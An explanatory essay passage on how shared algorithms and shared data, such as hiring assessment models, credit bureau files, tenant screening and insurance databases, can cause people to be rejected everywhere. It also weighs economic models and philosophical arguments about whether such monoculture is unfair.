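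The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains how an average can hide such gaps. If a vendor's models often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. This may have happened in places, but because very few positions were flagged for disadvantaging white applicants, the average probably hid most of the gaps by mixing them with the many positions where the gap was small.

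The summary also goes a little further than the paper. It says the system "discriminated" against 26% of Black applicants, but the 26% is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position was higher, at 30.7%. And a flag under the four-fifths rule is a reason to investigate, not proof that an employer broke the law. An employer may be able to defend a test that serves a genuine business need, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have worked as well.

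No one yet knows what caused the gaps. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them in training to avoid such gaps. The people who later applied may have differed from those in the training data. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. She mentions a friend's remark that taking risks looks very different to someone in poverty than to someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees the models learned from weren't very diverse.

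The uneven gaps matter to an individual applicant because, as Kline and colleagues point out, job seekers can avoid discrimination by looking elsewhere only if some employers discriminate less than others. In their experiment, the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. At pymetrics, about nine in ten of the positions tested had no flag for Black applicants, so someone screened by a biased model could often have found a fairer one by applying for another position. But applicants had no way to tell which positions had the fairer models, and from the vendor's published average they would have concluded that there was nothing to avoid.

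### Were the rejections mistakes?

Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the rejected applicants would have been good at the job, because they had no independent measure of ability and didn't know whether the models picked people who later did well. As with the two banks that correctly refuse the same 200 people, some of the overlap may come from employers rightly turning down the same unsuitable applicants. This limitation doesn't affect the findings about race in the same way, because the four-fifths rule compares groups' success rates regardless of who deserved to succeed.

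The simulation gives some reason to doubt that people who were repeatedly rejected were unemployable, because every person in it passed at least 52 models. But someone can still be unsuitable for all of the four or ten jobs they happened to choose, and passing a model doesn't prove that a person can do the work.

Another concern is that pymetrics trained its models on employees who weren't necessarily the best performers and random players who hadn't failed in the role. placementist calls the tool biased and unvalidated, concluding that the models learned who resembles the existing staff instead of who can do the job. That is a reasonable description of the training method, but people who hold a job have usually shown that they can do it to some extent, so resembling them might still be informative. The study contains no evidence on whether the scores predict performance. According to Lichtenberg,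 the vendor's current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

placementist also objects that the paper opens with figures about HireVue, a much larger vendor with different products, and then studies pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues agree that their results may not apply to other kinds of screening, such as software that reads CVs. An applicant can revise a CV between applications, which makes it easier to get a different answer. On the other hand, a vendor that served most large employers would leave its rejected applicants with fewer places to go.

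For most people whom pymetrics turned down, the obvious next step was to apply to an employer that didn't use it. The vendor's records don't cover those applications, so they show how hard it was to get a different result from pymetrics, but not how many people got one elsewhere.

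## What happens when lenders, landlords and insurers draw on the same data?

An employer that doesn't use pymetrics never sees an applicant's game results, but a new lender will usually request the same credit file as the last one. If that file contains an error, lenders with entirely different models can make the same mistake about the applicant.

### How does one false entry reach several lenders?

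The information in a credit file comes from "furnishers", the lenders, debt collectors, public offices and others that report how people have paid. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), about 30,000 furnishers voluntarily sent information to three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which held files on roughly 200 million people. The bureaus match each item to a person using details such as name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. That last number is often missing or mistyped, so the bureaus will accept an item with the wrong one if the other details match well enough.

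Suppose a woman with the electrician's name once lived at the electrician's address and later missed three car payments. A bureau might add them to the electrician's file. One bank relies on a score that FICO, a scoring company, calculates from the file, another runs its own model on the raw file, and a third has a loan officer read it. All three methods start from the same missed payments.

*Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) notes that US banks usually consult all the major bureaus, so an error at one bureau can reach many banks. A bank that compares the bureaus' files might also notice that they disagree. The table shows where someone could catch the error.

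| Stage | Who could catch it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| A creditor reports the missed payments | The creditor | Its own records may be wrong |
| A bureau adds them to a file | The bureau | It accepts imperfect matches |
| A company calculates a score | Hardly anyone | The formula takes the file as given |
| A bank assesses the application | A loan officer who questions the applicant | The decision may be automated |
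| The bank refuses | The applicant | She has to get the report, spot the error and dispute it |

The last stage depends on the notice that a bank must send when it refuses someone because of a credit report. The FTC explains that this notice must mention the right to a free copy of the report. Applying to another bank does not correct the error, although a second refusal should bring a second notice. The one advantage of a shared error is that correcting it once in the file helps with every lender, whereas faults in five banks' models need five separate repairs.

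Switching also changes which errors remain among people who are still being refused. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have a false entry that makes every bank refuse them, and each bank independently refuses 30% of the rest. Among qualified applicants refused by the first bank they try, about 3% have the false entry. That share rises to 27% among those refused by three banks in a row and 81% among those refused by five. The 1% is an illustration, but the pattern holds for any shared error. Trying more banks gets people past mistakes peculiar to one bank, so someone who keeps being turned down has good reason to check their file before applying to another.

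### How common are serious errors?

The best-known evidence is from a study the FTC completed in 2012. The agency asked 1,001 people to review their credit reports with a trained helper and dispute any error that might affect their credit standing.

| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
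| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

More than half of the 129 people saw their scores change by fewer than 20 points, and the FTC reported a change of more than 100 points for only about one participant in 250. A small error can still matter more to someone just below a lender's cut-off than a large error does to someone far above it.

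These figures depend on the bureaus' decisions, because the study counted an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report. The FTC later interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the item was right and 84 still thought something was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to drop the matter, often because it didn't seem important or they had no time.

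FICO's *Credit Reports Are More Reliable Than They Get Credit For* gives a lower estimate, from a study sponsored by the credit bureaus. In that study, fewer than 1% of reports led to a dispute that raised the score by 25 points or more, while the FTC found a change of more than 25 points for about 5% of participants. Part of the gap arises because the industry study counted reports and the FTC counted people, who each have three reports. But even if each affected participant had an error in only one report, the FTC's figure would be about 1.7% of reports, so the studies still disagree. The share of people is the more useful measure for someone refused a loan, because one bad report can be enough for a refusal.

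No comparable national study seems to have replaced the FTC's. The National Consumer Law Center was still citing the FTC study's results in June 2026 (NCLC, 2026). The newest official figures count complaints, which are a poor guide to how many files contain errors. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports, 88% of all the complaints it received (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). About 5.1 million concerned the three national bureaus.

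NCLC writes that 5 million people complained about the bureaus, but the CFPB warns against equating complaints with people. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single session and file more complaints later. Complaints about credit reports ran at almost three times the average monthly rate of the previous two years, and it is hard to believe that the files worsened that much so quickly. The CFPB attributes some of the growth to credit repair firms, social media advice and AI tools.

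### Why can an error survive a dispute?

Complaints do show what happens to people who try to correct a file. ProPublica (2026) reports that Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, saw her credit score fall by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The company managing the loan confirmed in a letter that she didn't owe it. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, and in January 2026 she sued them.

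Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, had the opposite problem. The bureaus' records of his mortgage disappeared, including a decade of payment history. He told ProPublica that he tried several lenders but couldn't refinance his home or his car, and that each said he didn't have enough years of credit. This is the clearest example here of switching failing because of shared data. Nothing suggests that the lenders shared a model, and their answer was reasonable given the file they had.

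Limited staffing may help explain why such errors survive. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items, or roughly 220,000 items each. The company says it has since added staff. It and the other bureaus also say many complaints are illegitimate, including large numbers from credit repair firms that try to remove accurate information.

Regulatory pressure seems to affect how often credit bureaus resolve complaints in the consumer's favour. ProPublica found that Experian did so for nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, as the Trump administration cut back the CFPB. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had agreed to a binding order to reform its dispute process just before the administration took office, showed no similar fall. A rise in illegitimate complaints could also have lowered the rates, and TransUnion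 says it changed how it handles complaints from third parties.

A person may also have to dispute the same error with each of the three bureaus. One Texan complained to all three about a fraudulent account, and only Equifax provided relief. Corrections do tend to last, though. When the FTC checked 202 corrected files a year later, a deleted item had reappeared in only two. A later section covers the legal duties to correct records and the EU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

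### What if the file is accurate but nearly empty?

A credit file can be accurate and still mislead lenders. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) estimates that 7 million US adults have no credit record and another 25 million have files too thin to produce a score, together about 12% of adults. The CFPB's earlier estimate of adults with no record was much higher. After correcting its method, the CFPB roughly halved that estimate and moved most of the difference to the group with unscored files.

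Many more people have a score based on little evidence. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit records of 50 million Americans to test how well a common score predicted later default among mortgage applicants. For applicants whom lenders had refused, and who therefore had no mortgage to default on, they checked repayment of other debts, such as car loans.

The score worked 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income applicants, as measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a score ranks a random person who defaults as riskier than a random person who doesn't. Blattner and Nelson tried to fix the problem with better modelling. They trained separate models for each group, gave some groups more weight, and used machine learning on hundreds of features of the files. None of this closed much of the gap.

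Differences in the data explained about half of the gap. Some groups' files covered fewer loans or fewer years, for example, or contained more past defaults. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson think it reflects differences in how creditors report defaults and in how predictable default is in the first place.

A noisy score hurts good applicants because a sensible lender gives it less weight. Suppose the average applicant's quality is 0, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of n. If both follow a bell curve, the lender's best estimate of someone's quality is:

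score / (1 + n²)

Suppose the noise, n, is 0.5 for applicants with full files. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, so their n would be 1.1. If one applicant from each group scores 2, the lender's estimate is 1.6 for the applicant with the full file and 0.9 for the minority applicant. A lender that requires an estimate above 1 would lend only to the first, even if both would repay.

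Noise can help an applicant when the lender is lenient. If the lender accepted anyone above −1, an applicant with a noisy score of −2 would get a loan that someone with a precise score of −2 would not. But a strict lender will turn away many good applicants with thin files, and other strict lenders will too, because they are all making the best use of the same weak evidence. Only new evidence, such as the electrician's order book, would help these applicants.

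In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for everyone would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the extra approvals among minority applicants would go to people lenders should already have accepted. Refusals also leave people with thinner credit files in the future, because someone who can't borrow can't build a record of repaying.

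### What do people do after a refusal?

Agarwal and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence on what happens when people apply for mortgages more than once. They studied 1.3 million US mortgages from 2001 to 2011 and a separate set of 3.26 million applications. They measured how widely each person had searched by counting the credit checks on that person's file in the 45 days before the final application.

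Shopping around should lead to cheaper loans, and borrowers with more credit checks did pay lower rates, up to three checks. Beyond that, people who had searched more paid higher rates and were more likely to default. A borrower with five checks was about 49% more likely to default in a given year than a similar borrower with one. Agarwal and colleagues explain that both bargain hunters and people whom lenders keep refusing search widely. Among borrowers with almost no chance of refusal, more searching went with lower rates throughout, which supports their explanation.

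People with more credit checks were less likely to be approved for a loan, even though the second lender didn't know about the first refusal, and those who did get a loan were less likely to repay it. This is evidence that lenders who refuse the same person are often right about the risk, so repeated refusals alone don't show that a shared record is wrong. The default figures don't prove that the refusals were justified either, because they leave out everyone who never got a loan. The researchers also assume that a higher interest rate doesn't itself make people default.

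Refusals raise the cost of switching even for people who succeed. In the model, each extra search costs the average borrower as much as 0.3 percentage points on the interest rate, or about $30 a month on a typical loan. If a lender approves someone with probability p, a search that costs c is worth making only if the expected saving, if approved, is at least c/p. Someone with a 50% chance of approval therefore behaves as if searching cost twice as much, and may sensibly accept a poor offer that a safer borrower would turn down.

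When lenders draw on the same data, they can charge more. Agarwal and colleagues simulate a market in which half of lenders approve members of one group at half the usual rate. Average mortgage rates rise by 0.29 percentage points, and members of the group pay more even if they borrow from a lender that treats them fairly. By analogy, a false entry that deters only some lenders could still let the others charge the borrower more.

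Some rejected applicants succeed by returning to the same lender. Freddie Mac (2022), a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, surveyed 1,531 people who had been refused a mortgage in the previous four years. Among those who later got one, 78% said they had reapplied to the same lender. Of those still without one, only 17% expected to do so. The first group may have had easier problems, such as a missing document, so returning to the same lender may not be why they succeeded. Still, the result suggests that fixing an application is often a real alternative to switching lenders.

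None of this shows how many people are refused by every lender. Agarwal and colleagues assume that everyone eventually gets a loan, and they drop applications with more than 11 credit checks to fit that assumption. A national survey cited by Freddie Mac can identify people who were refused before getting a mortgage, but it doesn't cover those who never got one. Researchers don't seem to have followed refused borrowers from lender to lender as Bommasani and colleagues followed job applicants, so systemic rejection in lending remains unmeasured.

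### Do repeated applications damage a credit file?

When someone formally applies for credit, the lender's check appears on their file and may lower their score, usually by a few points. The file doesn't show whether the lender turned them down. Their score isn't affected when they check their own file, or by many of the quick checks that lenders use to give an estimate.

Mortgage applicants get extra protection when they shop around. According to Agarwal and colleagues, several credit checks within 45 days count as one in the score, and bureaus don't show recent applications to other lenders during that time. A lender that could see them would have a reason to charge frequent applicants more, given how often they default. The rule withholds this useful information so that people can compare lenders. Credit card applications generally get no such allowance, and each one can count separately.

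The protection works better for someone comparing offers than for someone who has to correct a file first. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), all three bureaus had recently been taking more than 50 days on average to answer complaints sent through the CFPB. Direct disputes normally have a 30-day limit, but anyone who also needs the complaint process will probably miss the 45-day window. If the electrician then starts again, the new checks count separately from the earlier ones.

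### Tenants, drivers and bank customers

A bad credit file can hurt people outside the loan market. Blattner and Nelson note that landlords, insurers and employers also use credit scores, and people told the CFPB that they had lost apartments and jobs because of errors in their reports. Someone who can't get a mortgage because their file wrongly lists another person's debt may therefore have trouble renting for the same reason.

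Landlords also buy tenant-screening reports, which often add eviction and criminal records, with their own errors, to the credit file. In 2023, TransUnion's tenant-screening business agreed to pay $15 million to settle US regulators' allegations that it hadn't done enough to keep eviction records accurate. The regulators alleged that some reports included sealed cases or listed one case several times. A tenant who applied to another landlord who used the same screening company could expect the same report.

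Insurers share records of past claims. The best-known US database, C.L.U.E., belongs to the data company LexisNexis and holds up to seven years of motor and home claims. LexisNexis has also given insurers data on how people drive. In 2024, the New York Times reported that a Chevrolet driver's premium had risen by 21%. Other insurers also quoted him high prices, and an agent told him that his LexisNexis report was one reason. He could still get insurance, but the shared record made switching less useful. The record of his trips may also have been accurate, leaving him no mistake to correct.

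Banks use similar databases to decide who can open an account. ChexSystems lists accounts that banks closed because of unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, generally for up to five years. In 2014, under an agreement with New York's attorney general, Capital One stopped using it to predict which customers might run up debts but kept using it to detect past fraud. Two banks that use the same database can therefore treat the same person differently if they disagree about which entries matter.

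These cases show that shared records can follow people from one firm to another, but not how often they do. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have been turned away by every landlord, insurer or bank in an area because of one record.

### What would people lose without shared records?

Shared records exist partly to stop people from escaping their history by switching providers. If someone cheats one bank with false cheques, the next bank wants to know, since its honest customers would otherwise bear some of the cost. Lenders also need to see what a person already owes. Otherwise, five lenders could each make a loan that the borrower could afford alone but not with the other four.

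Honest borrowers gain as well. If only your current bank knows that you have always paid on time, another bank may charge you more because it can't see your record. Your own bank then has little reason to offer you a better deal. A shared file lets other banks see your good record, which makes your threat to switch more credible. The FTC adds that these records let lenders make quick and generally reliable decisions, so people can get credit within minutes of applying.

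The evidence on thin files also supports sharing more of some kinds of data. The FTC gives rent payments as an example of data that would make files more complete. If landlords reported rent payments, a tenant who has paid on time for years but never borrowed might have a payment record that lenders could see. However, landlords' reporting mistakes could then damage tenants' credit files.

Abdul-Bey needed the shared record to switch lenders. Lenders turned him down because his ten years of mortgage payments were missing from it. Without credit bureaus, every lender except his own would also have lacked a record of those payments.

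## Does a shared model shut out more people, and is that unfair?

In hiring, a shared model may not leave more people with nothing, though people usually worry that it will if every firm refuses the same applicants. If 100 people want 90 jobs, ten of them will go without, whether or not the employers share a model. Hedden and Raghavan base much of their defence of monoculture on the view that a shared model changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do.

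### Three candidates and two jobs

In their smallest example, Anna, Ben and Cara compete for two jobs. Firm 1 hires the person it ranks first, and Firm 2 then hires whichever of the other two it ranks higher. We know nothing about the algorithms, so we treat every possible ranking as equally likely.

If the firms share a ranking, Cara misses out only when she comes last. That happens in two of the six possible orders, so her chance of missing out is one in three.

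If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. Cara misses out in the six pairs where Firm 1 puts Anna first and Firm 2 prefers Ben to Cara. She also misses out in the six where Firm 1 puts Ben first and Firm 2 prefers Anna to Cara. That makes 12 pairs out of 36, which is again one in three.

Separate rankings give Cara a second assessment, but they can also leave her without a job when both firms rank her second. If Firm 1's order is Anna, Cara, Ben and Firm 2's is Ben, Cara, Anna, the firms hire Anna and Ben. With a shared ranking, the runner-up always gets the second job.

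The example treats rankings as random, so they carry no information about who is good at the job. When rankings do carry that information, sharing one can affect who ends up without a job. In the earlier example with Priya, which used Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, one of the three candidates always went without a job, but a shared ranking made it slightly more likely to be her.

### Who loses when there are many employers?

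Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the question to a market with many firms and applicants. Each applicant has a true value, but firms see only a score, which is that value plus random noise. Firms that share a model all see the same score for an applicant, while firms with separate models each see a score with its own independent noise. There are fewer places than applicants, all firms are the same size, and applicants differ at random in which firms they prefer.

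An outcome in the model is stable if no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they ended up with. Peng and Garg show that in a stable outcome every firm uses the same cutoff. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above the cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff is set at the level that fills every place.

Someone with true value v therefore gets a job if v plus the noise exceeds the cutoff. With separate models, only the applicant's highest score matters, because one offer is enough. More people would then pass any given cutoff, so the cutoff must be higher to keep the number of hires equal to the number of places. With a shared model, the cutoff is lower and the total number of hires is the same.

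We can calculate an applicant's chance of getting a job in a case that Peng and Garg simulate. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the noise is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. The cutoff is 0.5 with a shared model. With separate models, it rises to about 0.83 for five firms and about 0.96 for 25. The table shows the resulting chances.

| True value | Shared model | Five firms, separate models | 25 firms, separate models |
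|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Half of all applicants go without a job in every column. But under a shared model, they include a quarter of the people whose true value is 0.75, who are better than three-quarters of their competitors. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, separate models come to select almost exactly the best applicants, even if each model is quite inaccurate. A shared model makes the same mistakes however many firms use it. Peng and Garg conclude that a shared model puts well-qualified people at greater risk of systemic exclusion, although the overall risk stays the same.

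This result holds only if extreme errors are rare. If firms occasionally overrate someone wildly, the highest of 25 scores reflects luck more than ability, and in the worst case separate models fill the jobs at random. The result also assumes the models' errors are independent. Since real models tend to misjudge the same people, the true figures for separate models probably lie between the columns.

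Peng and Garg also tested the idea with models trained on census data to predict whether people had high incomes. They compared markets where five firms each used a different model with markets where all five shared one of those models. In Texas, firms using different models selected people more accurately than firms sharing even the best of the five in 47 of 50 comparisons. In California, they did so in only 19 of 50, though they beat the average shared model in 44. Each model used a different pair of facts about a person, so these models may have differed more than competing commercial products do.

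### What do accepted applicants gain?

A shared model is good for the people it favours, because anyone who passes the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take the one they like best. In the example above, everyone hired under a shared model gets their first choice. With separate models, only 44% of those hired do if there are five firms, and 29% if there are 25. Hedden and Raghavan add that people with several offers may be able to negotiate higher pay, though most of the research on this concerns people who already have a job.

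For many good applicants, then, a shared model offers a better chance of their favourite job but a higher risk of no job. Under a shared model, someone with a true value of 0.75 has a 75% chance of their favourite job and a 25% chance of nothing. With five separate models, they have a 93% chance of some job but only a 42% chance of their favourite. A person with savings might reasonably prefer the shared model.

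In Peng and Garg's model, however, switching firms doesn't help, because anyone who fails at one firm using the shared model fails at all of them. They count this partly as a benefit, because not everyone can apply widely. US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through one common system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. A shared model removes the advantage of applying widely, but only by making further applications useless to everyone, including people it has misjudged.

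Switching helps more in Hedden and Raghavan's example, because the runner-up at the first firm can get a job at the second. But the runner-up succeeds only because a higher-ranked rival is no longer competing. The second firm uses the same ranking, so someone wrongly placed near the bottom may still be without a job when all the positions are filled.

### When does sharing shut out more people?

The argument about numbers applies to fixed-capacity decisions, in which accepting one person uses up a place. In a threshold decision, such as whether to make a loan, a bank can accept everyone who passes its mark. Hedden and Raghavan agree that separate models would let more people through if the mark stayed the same. They reply that in hiring, this would mean separate models create more jobs, which they see no reason to expect. But separate models could well lead to more loans.

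Suppose the scores in the last example decide loans instead of jobs. Applicants with a true value above 0.5 would repay, and the rest wouldn't. If one of the five banks refuses an applicant, they apply to the other four.

| | Good borrowers refused by every bank | Bad borrowers accepted by at least one | All applicants refused by every bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared model, mark of 0.5** | 25% | 25% | 50% |
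| **Separate models, mark of 0.5** | 0.5% | 67% | 17% |
| **Separate models, mark of 0.83** | 11% | 11% | 50% |

If the mark stays at 0.5, sharing a model triples the number of people who can't get a loan anywhere and increases the number of good borrowers among them about fiftyfold. The correlated refusals accumulate because no one else receives the loan that the electrician didn't get.

But banks might not leave the mark at 0.5. In the second row, two-thirds of the bad borrowers get a loan, because they need only one bank to overrate them. Banks that lost money on these loans would become stricter. In the last row, they have raised the mark until they accept the same number of people as they would with a shared model. Even then, the shared model shuts out more than twice as many good borrowers.

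It matters a lot where real lending falls between the last two rows, and Hedden and Raghavan place it close to the last one. They reason that lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend, and that someone who has mortgaged their house usually can't take out a second mortgage on it. That seems doubtful for the electrician, because unless her bank is short of money, lending to her doesn't stop it lending to the next customer. But banks do have to care about their losses, and Agarwal and colleagues found that mortgage borrowers who had searched most widely defaulted more often. Sharing a model probably does increase the total number of refusals, but by less than it would if banks never adjusted their marks.

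Renting is close to a fixed-capacity decision, because a landlord with one flat will let it to someone. But a motor insurer can usually accept one more driver without turning another away, so a model that many insurers share could increase the number of people without cover.

### Can everyone chase the same candidates?

Even in hiring, the number of people shut out isn't completely fixed. A person can usually hold only one full-time job but can have many interviews. When all 20 firms in Kim and colleagues' simulation used one model, they interviewed the same quarter of the applicants, so each of those applicants had 20 interviews and the rest had none. The simulation counted people without interviews and didn't include the limit of one job per applicant, so its results are compatible with Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs.

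Jobs can also go unfilled when many firms interview the same applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that see the same scores and have time for only a few interviews. An applicant's score is their probability of passing an interview. Every firm makes an offer to everyone who passes, and people with several offers accept one at random.

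Suppose two firms can each interview one person. The top candidate has a 90% chance of passing and the runner-up has an 80% chance. If both firms interview the top candidate and reach the same verdict, they will make 0.9 hires between them on average. If one interviews the runner-up instead, they will make 1.7. A firm that expects the other to interview the top candidate will choose the runner-up, because an 80% chance of a hire is better than half of a 90% chance.

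Baek and colleagues show that firms anticipating each other in this way do almost as well as if a central planner had assigned the interviews. A firm may adopt an odd-looking strategy, such as interviewing the top and third tenths of applicants but skipping the second because too many rivals want those applicants. When each firm can interview only a tiny share of applicants, ten firms that spread out fill nearly ten times as many jobs as ten that all pursue the highest scorers.

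To do this, firms need to know how many others are interviewing each candidate. They generally can't work this out from their own records, since it could take hundreds of observations just to learn which of two groups is the better choice. The hiring platform would have to tell them.

The model probably exaggerates how many jobs would stay empty, because its firms interview only once. A real employer whose candidate went elsewhere would go back to the list. In an extension where firms keep interviewing until they meet a target, firms that all pursue the top scorers can still fill their jobs, but they need far more interviews. Spreading out mainly benefits people with good scores. If the shared model wrongly gives someone a score near zero, no firm has a reason to interview them, however well it anticipates its rivals.

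### How much worse can the hires get?

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, ask how much firms can lose in total when each chooses its own source of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.) The price of anarchy is the total value of the best possible set of hires divided by the total value of the hires firms make when each acts in its own interest. They prove that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, as long as the rankings meet a condition explained below. Firms that choose selfishly therefore lose at most half the total value they could have had.

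In the case closest to the limit, a huge pool contains only two good candidates, who are almost equally good. One vendor's ranking always puts the better one first and everyone else in random order. Another vendor's ranking reliably puts both near the top. If all the firms used the second ranking, they would hire both good candidates. But each firm prefers the first, which guarantees the best candidate to whichever firm chooses first, so the firms almost always miss the other good candidate. Every firm could use either ranking, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong one to share.

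Hedden and Raghavan take the bound as evidence that letting firms share a model can do only modest harm. The bound allows a loss of half the value in the worst case, which wouldn't be modest, although most cases should be much better. More importantly for applicants, the bound is about the total value of the people hired. In the model behind it, every firm hires exactly one person, so the number of applicants left without a job can't change, and we can't tell from the total who they are.

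The bound also assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Bias can violate this assumption. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the bound rises from 2 to 5. If there is no limit on how badly a ranking can err, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The guarantee is weakest when a model consistently underrates certain people, and that is when they most need another firm to judge them differently.

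### When does a refusal wrong someone?

Sharing a model may be unfair to the people shut out even if it doesn't increase their number. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, begin with a single employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. This is a foolish way to choose staff, but they argue that it doesn't wrong the people it excludes.

Creel and Hellman reach that conclusion by asking what people mean when they call a decision arbitrary. The most plausible answer is that the decision-maker used a method that doesn't serve its own aims. The electrician's complaint would then be that her bank should have pursued its profits more competently, and it's hard to see why the bank would owe her that. Creel and Hellman allow for other complaints, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise to judge applicants by certain criteria, but those decisions are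 wrong for reasons other than being arbitrary.

Creel and Hellman reach a different verdict when many employers rely on the same model. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data happened to be poor employees, so the model learns to reject everyone who went there. One employer using that model does a Williams graduate little harm. If most employers use it, or use models trained on the same data, the graduate loses access to much of the job market. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from an important area of life requires a justification, and that the need is greater the more complete the exclusion and the more important the area. An arbitrary rule has no justification, whereas a rule that works is justified by helping the firm meet its aims, though even that may not be enough if the harm is severe.

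On this view, the electrician has no complaint against the first bank that refuses her, but she may have a serious one after the fifth refusal, even though the fifth bank did nothing the first hadn't. It is hard to say whom the complaint is against. No single bank shut her out of the market, so the whole arrangement seems to need justifying.

Creel and Hellman also leave a gap in the argument. They think proving that broad exclusion is wrong would take an article or book of its own, so they only point to several moral theories that would probably condemn it, including theories about people's capabilities, their autonomy and the position of the worst off. Those theories explain why it is bad to have no job or credit. But if the number of jobs is fixed, someone will go without one either way, and the theories don't obviously explain why it is worse to lose out because of one shared model than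 because of several separate refusals.

### What could the excluded reasonably reject?

Creel has since tried to fill that gap. According to MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel gave a talk asking whether it is unfair for a system's quirks to consistently exclude a small number of people, and whether the answer depends on bias. Hedden and Raghavan describe an unpublished manuscript that bases the argument on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an arrangement is wrong if the people living under it could reasonably reject the principles that allow it.

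Hedden and Raghavan report the argument that people excluded by a monoculture could reasonably reject it if a feasible, low-cost alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than just different people. Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its decisions, a remedy that a later section covers.

This argument is about the whole arrangement, so it doesn't depend on any one bank being at fault. But it requires an alternative that avoids moving the exclusion to someone else, which is hard to find in hiring. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, giving one of the excluded people a job means taking it from someone else, who could object in turn. Creel responds by counting the people who get past the first automated screening and reach a human, because that number isn't fixed.

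In lending, using separate models can reduce the number of people excluded, but it may be expensive. In the second row of the loan table, where the models are separate, almost all the good borrowers get loans, but so do two-thirds of the bad ones. The electrician's case for rejecting the shared model would be much stronger if banks could cheaply tell good borrowers from bad ones, for instance by looking at her order book.

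### Is one narrow gate unfair even if it is accurate?

Jain and colleagues consider the paths open to people rather than individual refusals. Following Fishkin, they judge a bottleneck by its legitimacy as well as its severity. Legitimacy depends on whether there is a good reason for the requirement, including whether the test is accurate. They argue that a bottleneck can be severe enough to justify intervening even if the test is legitimate.

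Their main illustration is a society in which only warriors live well, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if the contest is accurate and every child gets the same training, someone who would have made a fine musician or adviser still has a complaint, because the society offers only one route to a good life. An accurate credit score that every lender, landlord and employer relied on would raise a similar problem.

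Jain and colleagues don't think fairness requires a variety of models for its own sake. A single model could be acceptable if it gave many kinds of people a chance, and ten models that all favour the same people don't help anyone else. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. If the same 1% were excluded every year for 40 years, one person in a hundred would lose all 40. If the algorithm picked new people each year, the total number of lost years would be the same, but 40 people in a hundred would lose one year each and hardly anyone's life would be ruined.

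This answers the argument about fixed numbers better than Creel and Hellman do, because it explains why it matters who goes without even when the total can't change. But the example assumes a very rich society. If only half the people could have a good life each year, taking turns would still leave everyone badly off half the time, and choosing people at random each year would leave some with several bad years in a row.

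### Would separate models spread the losses?

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that separate models would spread bad luck more evenly. Suppose two firms each hire one person. Firm 1 ranks Anna first, Ben second and Cara third, and Firm 2 ranks them in the reverse order, so Anna and Cara get the jobs. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and Anna and Cara are hired again. Ben is unemployed both years because both firms always rank him second. If the firms had shared a ranking and a different person had come last in the second year, a different person would have been unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan add that any decent algorithm should respond to changes such as new qualifications.

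These are fair points about hiring year after year, but people usually switch providers over weeks. The electrician needs a van now, and her record won't change much between applying to one bank on Monday and another on Friday. Hedden and Raghavan also consider a strict monoculture in which one firm forwards an applicant's scores to the next, so the applicant can't improve them. They describe a model based only on features people can't change as a caricature. But as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, pymetrics comes close to this by reusing applicants' game results, although its clients' models often differ.

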